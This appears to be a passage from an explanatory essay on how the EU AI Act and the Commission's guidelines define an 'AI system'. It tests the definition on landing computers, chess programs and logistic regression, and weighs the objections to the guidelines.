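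The Proton-M rocket would score low on the controller scale. It handles a faulty sensor by having three channels vote, but its designers planned for that fault, and level 2 requires coping with faults that nobody specified in advance. A language-model agent can reach level 3 for goals, because people routinely give it instructions as vague as "find the interesting results in this data".

The environment scale measures what the designers know about the environment. If scientists learned everything about the Martian atmosphere, the entry vehicle's environment would drop from level 3 to level 0, and the same controller on the same flight would supposedly need less intelligence. The taxonomy therefore measures the difficulty of the job better than it measures the machine. It also has no single threshold for intelligence, so an engineer can use it to choose a controller for a mission without deciding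 whether that controller is intelligent.

### The definition in the EU AI Act

A law can't leave the question as a matter of degree, because companies have to know whether the law applies to them. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI and regulates others. According to Data Protection Report, a law firm's blog, fines for banned uses can reach 7 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover. With a few exceptions, the Act applies only to an "AI system", so a company's obligations depend largely on how the Act defines that term.

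Under Article 3(1), an AI system must be machine-based, with some autonomy and explicit or implicit objectives. It must also be a system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions, and these outputs must be able to influence physical or virtual environments. It may adapt after deployment, but it doesn't have to.

An electronic thermostat meets most of these conditions. It is a machine, it works without supervision, its objective is the set temperature, and its decisions change the room's temperature. Whether it meets the full definition therefore depends almost entirely on what "infers" means.

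Recital 12, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the law, excludes systems that run only on rules defined by people. It also says that inference can come from machine learning or from logic- and knowledge-based methods, which draw conclusions from knowledge that people have encoded. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with the inclusion of these knowledge-based methods. An early medical expert system, for example, reasons from rules that doctors supplied, so it seems to be both excluded and included.

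The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), adopted that July, are meant to make this workable. Under the guidelines, inference covers producing outputs from inputs, mainly while the system is in use, and deriving a model or algorithm from data, mainly while developers are building the system. A network that learns in a simulator and never changes again can therefore still qualify. The Commission also lists "search and optimisation methods" among the logic- and knowledge-based techniques.

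It then describes four groups of systems that may fall outside the definition:

- **Mathematical optimisation.** This covers systems that improve, speed up or approximate well-established methods. One example is a learned model that stands in for the slow calculation of clouds in a weather forecast. The Commission accepts that such systems can infer, but holds that they don't go beyond "basic data processing". Many years of established use may be a sign of this.
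- **Basic data processing.** This covers software that follows fixed instructions, such as a database that finds last month's customers or a spreadsheet without AI features.
- **Classical heuristics.** These are methods that find good approximate answers from experience-based rules. The example is a chess program that looks ahead on the assumption that each side will choose its best move, and scores positions without having learned from data.
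- **Simple prediction.** A program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature as last week's average is outside the definition, because a basic statistical rule performs just as well.

The chess example would surprise most people, since chess programs were among the first achievements of AI. Until 2020, the chess program Stockfish scored positions with a formula that its programmers had written, so it was probably outside the definition. Its programmers then added a trained network to do the scoring, which probably brought it inside the definition even though its job had not changed.

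The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also warns against applying the definition mechanically and says that no complete list of AI systems is possible.

### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in July 2026 without changing the definition of an AI system. The amending text, which is in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changes the definition of a "safety component" and adds definitions for two sizes of company. The official version on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, includes a new annex that lists technologies for the organisations that check high-risk products. One category includes AI systems "based on search and optimisation". The list does not define AI, but it makes it harder to argue that optimisation can never count as AI.

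The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) don't settle the matter either, because they deal with how dangerous a system's use is. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that under this draft a system must first meet the definition in Article 3(1), and that not all software does. The courts had not clarified the matter by May, when Smith (2026) reported in *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* that the first two cases at the Court of Justice to invoke the Act both concerned Article 86, which covers people's right to an explanation of certain decisions.

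### Three landing computers

Suppose that the Act applied to spacecraft, and that three rockets landed on the same pad with different computers.

The first rocket follows a sequence of engine commands that engineers fixed before launch. It is outside the definition because it carries out these commands without inferring anything from its input. This would be true even if the engineers had used a very advanced AI to work out the sequence, since the rocket itself would still only be carrying it out.

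The second computes its path in flight with an onboard optimiser. The case for including it is that it reasons from encoded knowledge, the equations of motion, and that the Commission lists optimisation as an AI technique and gives optimising a cost function as an example of an explicit objective. However, people wrote every step of the solver, and the Commission excludes some systems connected with established optimisation methods. Read literally, that exclusion covers systems that improve or speed up an optimiser, while the rocket uses an optimiser to compute its path. Inclusion seems slightly better supported, but a court could reasonably decide either way.

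If years of use make a system less likely to qualify as AI, the first rocket to land using a solver was more likely to qualify than the hundredth, even if both ran the same code. The change from "intelligent control" to "control" was similar, but here the label would have legal consequences.

The third computer, a trained network, clearly meets the definition if it learned by trial and error from a reward, because the Commission names reinforcement learning as an AI technique and gives a robot arm as an example. The classification is less clear if the network learned to imitate the solver. The Commission excludes some learned models that approximate parts of an optimisation problem and perform as well as the established method, and an imitating network has a similar purpose. But the Commission's examples of excluded models mostly help another system calculate faster. This network would steer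 the rocket by itself, so it probably still counts as AI.

A regulator could therefore treat two networks differently even if they had the same number of artificial neurons and gave the same commands. The table applies the definition to all six systems, including the different versions of the rocket, and again leaves aside whether the Act covers spacecraft or weapons.

| System | AI under the EU definition? | Main reason |
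|---|---|---|
| Unguided shell | No | It computes nothing |
| Thermostat | No | People wrote its only rule |
| Rocket with a fixed sequence | No | It carries out instructions |
| Rocket with an onboard optimiser | Unclear | The Commission both lists and partly excludes optimisation |
| Rocket with a network trained by reward | Yes | It learned its rule |
| Rocket with a network that imitates a solver | Probably | It learned its rule, but an exclusion might apply |
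| Homing missile | Probably not | Engineers derived its formula |
| Chess program | Probably | Training produced its scoring of positions |
| Language-model agent | Yes | It learned from data and generates content and decisions |

### Objections to the guidelines

When the draft guidelines came out, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, objected mainly that they contradict the Act in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). According to Recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling". ICCL takes this to mean that any one of the three is enough. Yet the Commission accepts in one sentence that certain optimisation methods can infer but denies that they go beyond basic data processing. The July version kept that sentence.

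ICCL also called it "bizarre" to exclude a method because people have used it for many years, and objected to using performance as a reason to exclude machine learning systems. It argued that the law covers logistic regression, which the Commission mentions as a well-established method, when it helps to make decisions about people.

Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A bank might use it to estimate whether a borrower will fail to repay a loan. In a very simple version, with d as the share of the borrower's income that goes to existing debts, the formula might be

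probability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 − 3d))

For a borrower who spends 40 percent of income on debts, this gives 31 percent. A computer found the numbers 2 and 3 by fitting the formula to past borrowers, which is learning from data. The formula is also that of a neural network with a single artificial neuron. If the law excludes a network with one neuron but covers one with a thousand, somebody has to set a cutoff between them, and the Commission does not specify one.

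ICCL is right about the contradiction. The recital doesn't distinguish between narrow and broad inference, and guidelines can't add that distinction to the law, so the Commission couldn't resolve the contradiction by replying that these methods infer only "in a narrow manner", the phrase it uses to introduce the exclusions. Excluding regression also matters in practice, because a wrongly refused loan harms the applicant just as much whether the lender used a simple formula or a large network. Data Protection Report points out that insurers and lenders often use regression to set terms and score customers, so excluding it could take many systems out of the rules for high-risk AI.

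### Whether a rough line is good enough

Laws often use rough lines for good reasons. A fixed voting age is easy to apply and saves testing every voter, even though nobody becomes mature on their eighteenth birthday. Data Protection Report suggests a similar reason for sparing long-established methods: the Act may be aimed at new technologies whose risks people don't yet understand. Regulators have had decades to learn how regression goes wrong. On this view, a method's age is a fair guide to whether it needs a new law, even though it's a poor way to judge the method's intelligence.

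Defining AI systems too broadly would also do limited harm. The Commission notes that the Act imposes no obligations for the vast majority of AI systems, because its duties depend mainly on what a system is for. A program that recommends films can meet the definition without its maker having to do much. Wrongly excluding a system is worse, because the people it affects lose the Act's protection even if the system is dangerous. This is a reason to define AI systems broadly and rely mainly on the rules about risk to determine which ones to regulate.

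The present line is rough, yet it is not easy to apply. A voting age is also a rough line, but it can be checked against a birth certificate, whereas the Commission wants a separate assessment of each system's architecture and functions. Data Protection Report advises companies to ask first whether the Act bans or regulates a system's use, and to examine the definition only if it does.

That advice also applies to the landing computers. A failure in any of the three could crash a rocket into someone, and under the 2026 amendment, an AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety counts as a safety component. A safety inspector would want to know how each computer can fail and how its makers tested it, even the one that follows a timetable.
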